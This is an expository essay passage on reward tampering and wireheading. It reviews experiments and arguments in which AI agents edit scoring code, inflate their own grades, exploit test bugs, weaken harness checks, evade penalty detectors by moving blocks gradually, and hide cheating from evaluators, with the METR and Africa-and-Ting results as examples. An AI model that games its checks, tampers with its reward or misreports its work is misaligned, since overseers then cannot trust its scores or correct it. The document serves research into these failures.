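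Penalties alone are fragile because an agent can learn to evade the detector that triggers them. The detector was another neural network, trained on examples of tampering, and it caught all the tampering by a standard agent it had not been trained on. But when Uesato and colleagues used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

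These results are averages over only two training runs per agent, although tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between runs for all but the standard agents. A more serious limitation is that the approval scores came from a network, which Uesato and colleagues had trained on true rewards in a version of the task without tampering, rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can follow a good supervisor even when the feedback channel can be corrupted, but not that people can supply such scores. They might find it especially hard to judge actions that the agent never carries out.

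### What still has to be out of reach

Uesato and colleagues aimed to handle an agent that can influence every feedback mechanism. Their proof allows the agent to change its score, but only by the same amount for every query. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise the score only for queries about those actions.

Suppose the robot's tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is scoring tampering. If p is the probability that the robot tampers, the expected update towards tampering becomes

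p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

This is negative when p is below 10% and positive when p is higher. A robot that rarely tampers at first would learn to stop, while one that starts by tampering 50% of the time would learn to tamper every time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee may hold when tampering is rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

The other designs have similar weak points. Value reinforcement learning needs some states in which the reward is known to be accurate, and the majority vote needs either a safe state or enough states that report rewards accurately. None of the proofs covers an agent that can edit the part of its program that compares the forecasts, counts the votes or draws the query. A language model whose reward is its own grades for its work lacks even the basic separation between agent and feedback.

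Better engineering can't remove the need for trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues point out that their impossibility result extends to decoupled feedback, because an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state gives the same false reports. Designers can only choose what to trust and make it hard for the agent to reach. Everitt and colleagues advise using several sources of feedback, so that a false report is more likely to be checked against a true one.

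Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. If the detector isn't used in training, the agent gets no reward for evading it. This protection would weaken if developers kept retraining agents until one passed, because that would select for agents the detector misses.

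## Do trained agents take over their own reward when they can?

In Uesato and colleagues' simulation, the standard agents tampered with their reward in 78% of episodes. They had found during training that moving certain blocks raised the score. It is less clear what an agent would do if it understood how to tamper but had never gained anything by it. Alex Turner expects most such agents to leave their reward alone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced planner would take control of its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their argument as a limiting case.

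### What reward does during training

In Turner's account, a learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat them in similar situations. This process doesn't require the agent to think about reward or want it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default.

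In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing the trash, the can and the movement of its arm, so the button strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. It could then press the button itself, but its training has never rewarded it for acting with the button in mind. It can also foresee that pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and that it would then leave the trash on the floor. The robot therefore judges the plan by its present values, although its designers never built in current-utility evaluation.

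The robot might still tamper with the button for a reason other than getting reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the idea, says it could seize the button to stop people from changing its values.

The cleaning robot that earned 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering shows how much depends on whether an agent ever tries. If it tampers with probability p, ordinary policy-gradient training changes its preference for tampering by an average of

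p(1 − p)(10 − 1)

per step. With p = 0.5, this is the +2.25 calculated earlier. With p = one in a million, it is about 0.000009, and the robot has only a 1% chance of tampering even once in 10,000 steps. A reward that the robot never receives can't train it. But a single success produces a large update, which makes a second attempt more likely. Turner's advice is to keep the button away from an agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

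Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that the proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Practical agents don't try every action, because an agent that did would quickly destroy itself.

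Others argue that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, and so for agents that want it. Turner answers with a case in which the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching red objects as much as for collecting reward, so the selection argument does not show which of these the agent will want. This reply works only as long as reward and the goal coincide. If agents can get more reward by tampering during training, selection favours those that tamper.

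Turner has since qualified his position. In 2022, he thought an agent at the start of training was no more likely to act on thoughts about reward than on thoughts about the colour of the walls. In 2025, he wrote that he had not understood what pretraining would change. A language model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already think about reward, and training may strengthen those thoughts. He now says the question is empirical. His argument never covered AIXI, which he agrees would wirehead.

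### Weak and strong drives

Byrnes expects agents to fall between Turner's robot and a pure reward-seeker, at least if they plan with a learned world model. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides such an agent into a planner that acts on its desires and a learning rule, pictured as a simple-minded "demon", that edits them. If the planner values an outcome at 10 points but the reward turns out to be −5, the learning rule lowers the value of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The planner pursues reward itself only if the learning rule has made the idea of reward attractive.

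Byrnes distinguishes two drives that could result:

- **Weak wireheading drive:** the agent wants more reward, other things being equal.
- **Strong wireheading drive:** the agent wants more reward and cares about nothing else.

He thinks nearly all people have something like the weak drive, since they want to feel good but also care about other things. He expects much the same of an AI that learns in this way. The demon may sometimes credit the reward signal, but it also credits food, friendship and anything else the planner is thinking about when a reward arrives.

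If the learning algorithm mainly credits whatever came slightly before a surprising reward, the reward signal arrives too late to get much credit. The order in which the agent learns things also matters, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Suppose the cleaning robot has learned that a clean floor predicts a reward of 1. Its prediction error is then zero, so the algorithm stops updating. If the robot later learns that a 1 in its reward register predicts the same reward, there is still no error, so it gains no desire for the register. Blocking in rats works the same way.

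This protection lasts only while the rewards match the robot's expectations. If the robot tampers once and receives 10, the error is 9, and the demon will credit whatever the robot was thinking about, which probably includes the register.

The agent may also have a built-in bias towards some explanations of its reward. Byrnes suggests that the brain may prefer explanations based on simple functions of sensory input over those based on abstract knowledge. A person knows about reward signals in the brain only as an abstract fact, so this bias would work against wireheading. It could encourage wireheading in a robot that receives its reward as one more sensor reading.

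Byrnes would not rely on any of this and still considers it a bad idea to control a robot with a reward button, though he doesn't think the robot would necessarily try to grab the button. He would like designers to find the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fix its desirability at neutral, but he has no method for this.

The writer Brian Tomasik (2014) gives reasons why agents might or might not wirehead. Simple learners may wirehead by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. Without boredom or diminishing returns, such a learner may keep using one source of reward until it dies. Evolution can correct this in animals by favouring those that find a common drug less rewarding, but a new machine has no such history. More sophisticated agents, whose goals depend on their beliefs about the world, have better protection. They can't wirehead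 on purpose unless they know how, and if they know how, they can see that it would defeat their present goals. They might still do it by mistake, for example by changing their own code without realising that the change corrupts their goals. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of AI systems that did wirehead.

The three authors mostly agree about an agent that has already gained from tampering, but they differ more about one that has only learned how to tamper.

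| Author | Agent that profited from tampering in training | Agent that only knows how to tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Probably does it again | Leaves its reward alone, unless training has strengthened thoughts about reward |
| Byrnes | Wants reward more, along with other things | May want reward, but weighs it against its other desires |
| Tomasik | Gets stuck on it if it is a simple learner | Refuses if it has goals about the world, except by mistake |

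Most experiments have tested the situation in the middle column, because the agents could tamper throughout training.

### Seeing an oracle that isn't there

D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* describes an agent that learned to tamper with its own input. NetHack is a dungeon game that shows the player, monsters and other characters as symbols on a grid. D'Oro, Martin Klissarov and their colleagues used a method called Motif to train agents to play it. They asked Llama 2, a language model, which message in each pair of game messages was better, then turned its judgements into a reward function and trained the agent on it.

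One task was to get next to a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down. The task's own reward function checked whether the oracle's symbol was in a cell near the player's. The researchers compared three agents:

- An agent with only the task reward never found the oracle and learned nothing.
- An agent with only the language model's reward played sensibly and cautiously but never found the oracle either.
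- An agent with the sum of the two rewards completed the task in 30% of runs.

The third agent completed the task without going to the oracle's level. It ran in circles for thousands of steps until a yellow mold appeared, then killed and ate it. The corpse is a hallucinogen that makes other monsters look like random creatures and characters. The agent then stood beside a monster, without attacking it, until the monster looked like the oracle.

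A NetHack player doubted that this could work. There are about 385 types of monster, so an agent would need some 137 turns beside one to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle, and a new character would not survive that long. One of the lead researchers then found that pressing "Enter" changed the hallucinated appearance without advancing the game's clock, so the monster never got a turn to attack. The player calculated that about 885 presses would give the agent a 90% chance of seeing the oracle.

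This is input tampering, because the reward function worked as written but on false input. The hallucination is like a delusion box whose output the agent can't choose but can resample as often as it likes. Designers could fix this by having the reward function check which character is really there instead of which symbol the screen shows.

The combined reward mattered because the task reward alone gave the agent nothing until it succeeded. From the language model's reward, the agent learned to stay alive, and it then survived long enough to discover the trick. D'Oro calls this "misalignment by composition", since each reward on its own had produced acceptable behaviour. "Acceptable" overstates how well the agent did with only the task reward, because it had learned nothing.

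According to a reply under D'Oro's post, the language model only scored messages from the game, and the agent discovered the trick through reinforcement learning. The case therefore fits Turner's account, in which an agent repeats actions that have led to reward. It does not show that the agent wanted reward or understood that the oracle was false.

A small change in the wording of the language model's prompt removed the behaviour, and the new agent went down through the levels to look for the oracle. D'Oro concludes that designers may find it hard to predict which version of such a system will tamper.

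### A proof about self-grading

Many methods for training language models now have the model judge its own answers. If the judgement sets the reward, the model can raise its reward by giving itself a higher mark. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove when doing so is the best choice, then test two models.

Their proof concerns an agent whose reward is always between 0 and 1 and which discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1. They make three assumptions:

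- Some tampering action gives an expected reward of 1 in every state.
- Every honest action gives an expected reward of at most r, where r is below 1.
- The tampering action is always available.

Like the hedonistic agent that gives itself the maximum utility, an agent that tampers at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. Now suppose that the agent acts honestly once and then does whatever is best. It receives at most r for the honest step, followed by at most γ/(1 − γ). The difference between the two plans is at least

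1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

This is always above zero, so tampering is strictly better. If honest work earns at most 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 by taking one honest step, however far ahead it looks.

For an experiment, Africa and Ting restate the assumptions as three conditions. The agent must be able to influence the measurement that sets its reward, it must keep this ability from round to round, and manipulation must continue to yield a higher reward than honest work. A model that grades itself automatically meets the first two. It meets the third as long as its answers are imperfect, because an honest grade for an imperfect answer is below 1.

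The lemma is a simpler version of Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box. There is no uncertainty about whether the box exists, and people can't switch the agent off, since tampering always remains available. The lemma describes only the best policy, which a learning algorithm might never find, so the experiment is still needed.

### Two models that marked their own work

Africa and Ting trained the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An external program scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

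The models trained under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the external score was the reward, and the model did not grade itself.
- **Honest:** the model graded itself, but the external score was still the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries quickly rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, grade inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not.

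The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the extra 0.37 comes from letting the grade set the reward. The other 0.55 doesn't depend on that. Africa and Ting call it baseline overconfidence, but some of it may come from scoring with ROUGE. A good summary can share few words with the reference, so a model could reasonably rate it higher than ROUGE does.

Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks because an honest attempt is less likely to earn a high reward. Another, simpler reason is that easy tasks leave less room for inflation. A model that always gives itself a reward of 1 has an inflation of 0.95 if its accuracy is 0.05, but only 0.25 if its accuracy is 0.75.

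Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat honest work and wireheading as additive sources of reward. But in the Selfgrade condition, correct answers affected reward only through the grade that followed. Mistral may already have been able to add single digits, and the new reward put little pressure on it to stop answering correctly.

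The experiment does not settle the dispute about what agents want. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, training strengthened that behaviour, so Turner and those who believe that the model seeks reward would both expect inflated grades. The designers also let the model write to the reward register, so it learned what to write there without having to bypass any safeguard. The case is closer to tampering than to gaming, because better grading criteria would not help as long as the model graded itself.

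Cutting the link between grade and reward removed most of the incentive to inflate grades, as the proofs about decoupling would suggest. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether people trust or deploy them, even if the grades never enter their reward. The experiment could not detect this kind of inflation, and it covered only two fairly small models, three tasks and one very simple form of manipulation. Larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it in less obvious ways.

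### Language models that can edit their scoring code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for tampering that training had not rewarded. They trained language models on a series of tasks that became easier to abuse. The early tasks rewarded milder faults, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. In the last task, which the researchers kept out of training, a model could edit the code that computed its own reward. Models trained on all the earlier tasks sometimes did so, though in well under 1% of trials. Retraining the models to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

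This result bears on the right-hand column of the table, because the models had never gained from editing their reward. It is hard to explain with a simple version of Turner's view, in which training strengthens only what the agent has already done. But the earlier tasks had rewarded the models for pursuing a score at the expense of the user's wishes, and that habit could carry over to a new opportunity. The study shows that gaming can lead to tampering, although tampering was rare and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage bad behaviour.

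More recent work measures how often models edit an evaluation without being trained to. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked language models to improve a machine-learning program. The models could also change the code that measured success, because it was in the same folder. The researchers kept a clean copy of this code outside the folder and compared its result with the one reported inside. They tested TinyLlama, a very small model, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, classify images and judge the sentiment of short texts.

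The models were prompted to improve the measured score, with no suggestion of tampering. When they could change the evaluation script, they edited it or otherwise changed how it calculated or reported the score in half of the episodes, and the reported scores were often well above the true ones. They never tried to read the hidden test data during training. When a clean outside copy of the script set the score, the edits no longer affected it, but this protection made the episodes about 25% to 31% slower.

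The behaviour is tampering, since the models changed the code that calculates the score. But the experiment is weak evidence about their motives, because any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, even if a confused model made it while trying to get the program to run. The rate was exactly one half for both models, and the episodes were split equally between two ways of setting up the agent. The agent may have edited the script every time in one setup and never in the other, in which case the rate would reflect the setups more than any general tendency to tamper.

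Atinafu and Cohen also ran a scripted attacker that both edited the evaluation script and read the hidden test data. It always succeeded when neither was protected. Protecting only one still let the attacker exploit the other, and only protecting both stopped it.

### An old set of tests in a new form

AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) is a set of small environments that separate the reward an agent sees from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine of these environments into text and tested four language models on them. They told each model which symbol represented it and which actions it could take, but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each environment.

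Only one of the environments, Tomato Watering, tests tampering with observations. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The table shows the average scores. The highest possible observed score is roughly 55, and the highest possible hidden score is roughly 15.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
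| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the models received reward for tomatoes that they had not watered. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps of the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. Any exploitation may have been accidental, because nobody had told the models what the bucket did or that the tomatoes needed water. A model that wandered around the garden could use the bucket by chance and produce a similar gap. A model that deliberately used the bucket to get reward should also have come much closer to 55.

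Such scores can also be misleading in another environment, Safe Interruptibility, where a tile may switch the agent off and the hidden score rewards agents that do not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a very high hidden score of 41, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, when the system shut it down, concluded that it had picked the item up.

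The models also did well in Whisky Gold, an environment where the agent can drink from a flask for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. Drinking is a simple case of damaging one's own decision module for immediate reward. All four scored near the maximum, so they seem either to have avoided the flask or to have lost little by drinking from it.

### What training added

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. These did not include Tomato Watering, so the training results cover gaming but not tampering.

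One of the four was Boat Race, in which an agent should complete laps of a track and gets reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. It can also earn this reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both observed reward and the hidden score. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 in observed reward by going back and forth, but their hidden score was close to zero.

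The smaller models could earn almost as much observed reward by moving back and forth as by completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training on the task, earned only about 24 in observed reward, though its hidden score was 48. The smaller models found the back-and-forth movement early, training strengthened it, and they never tried a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration. Turner's account would also predict it when two behaviours earn nearly the same reward and the agent finds one of them first.

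In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut. Its observed reward includes a penalty for doing so only if a supervisor is watching, while its hidden reward always includes the penalty. Both rewards improved for the largest model, but a gap persisted, with observed reward ending at about 40 and hidden reward at about 25.

Several changes to the training did not help. Çağatan and Zhao rewarded individual steps instead of whole episodes, let the models see more of their own history, and added a bonus for varied behaviour. They also tried a prompt that told the models to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The models explored more at first, but returned to the shortcut once they had found it.

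Telling a model the goal had a larger effect. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without any training, so its earlier failure was partly due to a lack of information about what the designers wanted. It still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had inferred the task from the grid alone.

### Tests of frontier models

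Evaluators have found both gaming and tampering in the most capable models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, gives examples from programming and AI research tasks. METR reports that some agents changed the tests or the scoring code, which is tampering. In other cases, agents found an existing answer that the scorer used to check their work, or exploited some other loophole. Those cases are closer to gaming, because the scorer still measured what its designers had programmed it to measure.

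According to METR, the models showed that they knew their behaviour went against the user's intentions, and when asked, they said they would not cheat. Confusion about the task therefore can't explain what they did, though it could still explain the agent's behaviour in the tomato garden.

A year later, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's account before publication. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the testing software, obtained answers it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. Most of this is gaming. Exploiting a bug would count as tampering only if the model used it to change the tests or the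 recorded result.

GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts to cheat.

The tests used finished models, so a high score did not feed back into training. The models tried to pass even though no reward would follow, which suggests that they were not seeking the reward signal itself. Turner could explain this as a habit from earlier training, when passing tests had brought reward. The behavior would also fit Byrnes's weak drive if training had made high scores attractive in themselves. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a test in which the learned habit leads to one action and a different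 action earns the higher score.

Developers can try to prevent such habits by having a monitor read the model's work during training and penalise any cheating it finds. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties prevented the cheats the monitor detected, but models still learned the ones it missed. Uesato and colleagues' agents had similarly learned to move the blocks a little at a time. The 2026 paper proposes GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's reports to control how the model learns. GRAFT is meant to benefit from a weak monitor without teaching the model to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

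Tampering can also outlast the task where it occurred. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its work. Each new version of the agent inherits the changes earlier versions made. If one version weakens a check to pass it, later versions start with the weaker check, and the damage can build up even if none of them tampers again.

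## Is module separation necessary for coherent agency?

An agent that weakens a check on its own work can no longer rely on that check to detect bad work. If it did the same to all its beliefs and standards, it would have no way to tell success from failure. This worry motivates the claim that an agent must keep its modules separate to be a coherent agent.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

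1. To pursue a goal in the world, an agent must be able to notice when its actions fail.
2. It notices failure by comparing its beliefs about the world with a standard of success.
3. If the part that seeks success controls the beliefs, they will show success whatever happens.
4. If that part controls the standard, every outcome will count as success.
5. Therefore, that part must control neither the beliefs nor the standard.

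An agent can be coherent in a weak or a strong sense. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is weakly coherent even after it starts using the delusion box, because it ranks all its plans by one number and picks the best. The argument depends on the strong sense, in which an agent has a goal about the world and keeps adjusting its actions to reach that goal as circumstances change. For example, a cleaning robot that is coherent in this sense goes back to a stain it didn't remove on the first pass.

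Premise 1 holds only where things can go wrong. If crumbs fell on the same spot every day, a robot could succeed by sweeping that spot on a schedule, without noticing anything. This wouldn't work in a busy office, where crumbs fall in different places. But the agent itself doesn't have to notice its failures. Natural selection has produced animals that are good at surviving because it removed the ones that failed, most of which never learned what they had done wrong.

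Premise 2 assumes that the agent has beliefs and a standard to compare them with. A simpler robot could scrub whenever it sees a dark patch and scrub again if the patch is still there. It responds to failure, but it has no separate record of how the floor is or should be.

Premise 3 does not justify its step from control to corruption. An agent that judges plans by its present values may be able to falsify its beliefs but have no reason to. The premise also ignores partial influence, which can delay an accurate belief without preventing it. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the floor is clean, and wishful thinking multiplies those odds by 148, the same factor as for the gambler with θ = 1. Each new picture is twice as likely if the floor is dirty as if it is clean, so it halves the odds. After seven pictures the robot still thinks the floor is probably clean, but after eight it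 puts the chance at 37%, and after twelve at about 3%.

The result is different if the wish acts on every picture. If each picture halves the odds and the wish then doubles them, the odds stay the same however much evidence arrives. Training a classifier by reward can have this effect, because the distortion grows with experience. Premise 3 is therefore true when the influence grows as fast as the evidence, but not when the influence has a fixed limit.

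Premise 4 needs a similar restriction. People often change their standards for good reasons, as when a music student learns to hear faults she used to miss. The argument holds only when the standard changes because the new one is easier to meet.

### When one part outgrows another

Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately simple agent with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem aims for accurate beliefs, and the instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to measure its progress toward the agent's goal. Once the instrumental subsystem is much more capable than the epistemic one, it may deceive the epistemic subsystem.

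A stronger planner can make the perception module useless as a check, even if the module itself gets no worse. Suppose the robot's perception module catches 99% of fake pictures, and the planner can work out in advance which fakes will pass. A planner that considers 10 independent fakes has about a 10% chance of finding one that works. A stronger planner that considers 100 has a 63% chance, and one that considers 1,000 has a chance of over 99.99%.

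Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs that are robust to relative scale, meaning that they don't depend on an agent's subsystems being similarly powerful. They compare the problem with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. Training can fail if either network gets too strong, because the other no longer receives a useful signal. They also note that an overly strong epistemic subsystem might cause its own problems.

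They admit that treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic. A real planner probably uses the same world model that it would have to fool. For instance, when the robot considers taping a photograph to its lens, it predicts that the next picture will be false. Demski makes a similar point about an idealised reasoner called a logical inductor. It would know about the plans of a decision-maker that relied on it and could compensate for them, so the decision-maker could not reliably fool it. This protection works only while the hardware and input channels are intact.

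Demski and Garrabrant's conclusion seems to count against separation. They want "a unified system that doesn't work at cross purposes to itself". The simple agent's two parts conflict because one optimizes only for truth and the other, the instrumental part, only for success. Separating them might stop the deception, but the instrumental part would still gain by getting around the separation.

They give three reasons why an agent might end up with conflicting parts anyway:

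- **Subgoals:** An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs. That part should care about stairs only as they fit into a house.
- **Pointers:** The stair-builder can't carry the whole goal of the larger system, so it needs a simpler instruction that refers back to that goal. It may then learn to convince the rest of the system that the stairs are good instead of building good stairs.
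- **Search:** A search for effective programs may find one that pursues a goal of its own. If the search is for programs that make pizza, the winner might just enjoy kneading dough.

Designers can probably separate or unify the parts they build themselves. Doing so is harder for parts that a search has produced, because people may not know those parts exist.

The two recommendations are compatible if separation means limiting how the parts can affect each other and unity means giving them a shared purpose. Byrnes describes the brain this way in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*. He divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, but advises against seeing them as competing agents and compares them to two connected gears in one machine.

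### Does learning to act require protected beliefs?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski comes closest to arguing that module separation is necessary. He writes that we seem to need an "incorruptible" epistemic system before an agent can learn to act, but he calls this part of the post intuitive and conjectural.

His reason is that learning to predict differs from learning to act. Suppose the robot predicts a 30% chance that the kitchen is dirty and then finds dirt there. It can tell at once that the prediction should have been higher. Now suppose it turns left and later receives a reward of 5. It can't tell whether the turn caused the reward or what it would have received by turning right. Learning to act therefore has to rely on prediction. In practice, an agent often learns to predict how much reward will follow, then uses those predictions to judge its actions.

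Demski illustrates the danger of corruption with an early learning method. In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland began work on systems of many small rules that paid one another. In an early scheme called the bucket brigade, rules that produced good results received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. A parasitic rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. If the parts being judged can influence the part that judges them, such parasites can destroy learning.

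But Demski is unhappy with his own conclusion. An agent with a protected epistemic layer tries to maximise utility when it acts and accuracy when it forms beliefs, which makes it look like two agents. He also doubts that such an agent would preserve its design when it improved itself, because an agent that broke free of the restriction would lose the structure that made it an agent. A reader replied that he wants his own beliefs to be accurate and treats them like a pocket calculator, a tool that doesn't have to share his goals.

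Strict protection also has a practical drawback. An agent can't predict everything, so it has to focus on what matters, and only its goals can determine what that is. If a robot's goals had no influence on its world model, it might study the pattern of the wallpaper as closely as the floor.

Policy-gradient learning is a possible exception to the claim. Suppose turning left brings a reward of 5, turning right brings 8, and the robot does each half the time. With the same update rule as in the tampering example, its preference for turning right changes by an average of

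(0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 5)/2 = 0.75

The robot learns to turn right without predicting either reward. Demski thought the method might work only if the agent keeps returning to similar situations, and pointed out that it is very noisy. In a later discussion, he accepted one version of it as a plausible counterexample.

He acknowledges evolution as another counterexample, since it adjusts genomes directly by their reproductive success. He replies that an animal can't learn this way during its life, because the method requires it to die.

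The two exceptions are evidence that an agent can learn without a protected store of beliefs, but it still must not be able to tamper with the source of its reward. The policy-gradient robot has no beliefs to corrupt, but if it could change its reward from 5 to 50, it would learn to do so.

### Walls, training signals and incentives

"Separate" can mean at least three things, each of which can fail while the others hold.

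| Kind of separation | In the cleaning robot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical wall | The reward program runs on a chip that the robot's software can't write to | The robot opens the case with its arm, or covers the lens |
| Limit on training signals | Correctly labelled pictures train the classifier, and reward trains only the planner | The planner avoids dirty rooms, or exploits errors in the world model |
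| No incentive to interfere | The planner could edit the reward program but rates the edit badly | Reward trains the classifier to overlook dirt, although no part planned it |

No physical agent can have a perfect barrier between its modules. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who affects a video game only through a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Nothing in the game can change Alexei's brain, but Emmy is made of the same material as her surroundings and has no well-defined input and output channels. A capable enough agent of Emmy's kind may find a way around a barrier between its modules. If coherence required a perfect barrier, no physical agent could be coherent, including people, who can alter their own brains with drugs.

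Limits on training signals are more realistic. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes argues that the brain needs such limits to avoid wishful thinking and wireheading. He thinks that prediction alone trains low-level sensory processing, and that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the main reward, learn little or nothing. If reward trained these two regions, they would learn to produce more reward.

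Prediction needs a limit too, because a predictor can raise its score by changing the world. Suppose the robot announces its forecasts to the office. A false forecast of a burst pipe would send everyone home and make the floors easy to predict for the rest of the day. Ordinary supervised training corrects the false forecast without crediting it for the easy ones that follow. Demski explains in *Partial Agency* that such training may give up some accuracy, which is what we want because a predictor should fit its forecasts to the world rather than change the world to fit them.

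Limits on training do not determine which goals a trained system will have. A capable predictor might learn the goal of keeping its recorded error low. It would then give accurate forecasts until it found a way to change the record.

According to the necessity argument, evidence of failure must keep reaching the agent's decisions and be strong enough to change them. No single one of the three kinds of separation is necessary for this. A robot with full access to its reward program can meet the condition if it has no wish to edit the program, and so can a robot that wants to edit it but can't. Training limits matter most for a learner with little foresight, because reward can distort its perception even if it never plans to tamper. For a capable planner, which might get around any restriction, having no incentive to tamper matters more.

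### Agents that mix everything together

Many trained systems have no clear modules. A fully factored agent has a world model, a planner and a reward function, and its designers can replace any of these without changing the others. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that many reinforcement-learning systems instead learn a value function or a policy directly, so what they know about acting depends on the reward that trained them.

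Mixing the modules saves a great deal of computation, because a learned policy stores the results of past planning and the agent doesn't have to plan from scratch at every step. Mixing also saves memory. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe the office, but the reward depends on only two of them. A table that gives the best action for every situation needs 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, if it covers all the facts, but only four if it covers just the relevant two.

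The small table makes the robot less flexible. If the owner later wants the robot to straighten the chairs, and its training ignored them, the table is useless. Millidge places full factoring at one end of a trade-off and sees no reason to treat it as the default or the ideal. He thinks that both humans and powerful deep-learning systems are only partly modular. *The Rank-One Corner* (Vakalis, 2026) supports the point about memory. A task needs only a few of the quantities that a world model could predict, and the training objective, rather than the model's capacity or observations, determines how many of these it learns to represent.

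Commenters objected to Millidge's use of the word "orthogonality", which usually refers to the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The revised version of *Orthogonality is expensive* separates that claim about design from Millidge's argument, which concerns only whether a finished agent can switch goals while it is running.

Cats may be examples of agents without cleanly separated modules. Alexander's *Practically a Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain. Nobody could then point to one place in the brain that holds the cat's goal, although the cat is clearly trying to catch the mouse. Yudkowsky adds that if the visual cortex does not change after such a failure, it is not part of this goal-seeking loop, so even this cat may have an important limit on what trains its vision.

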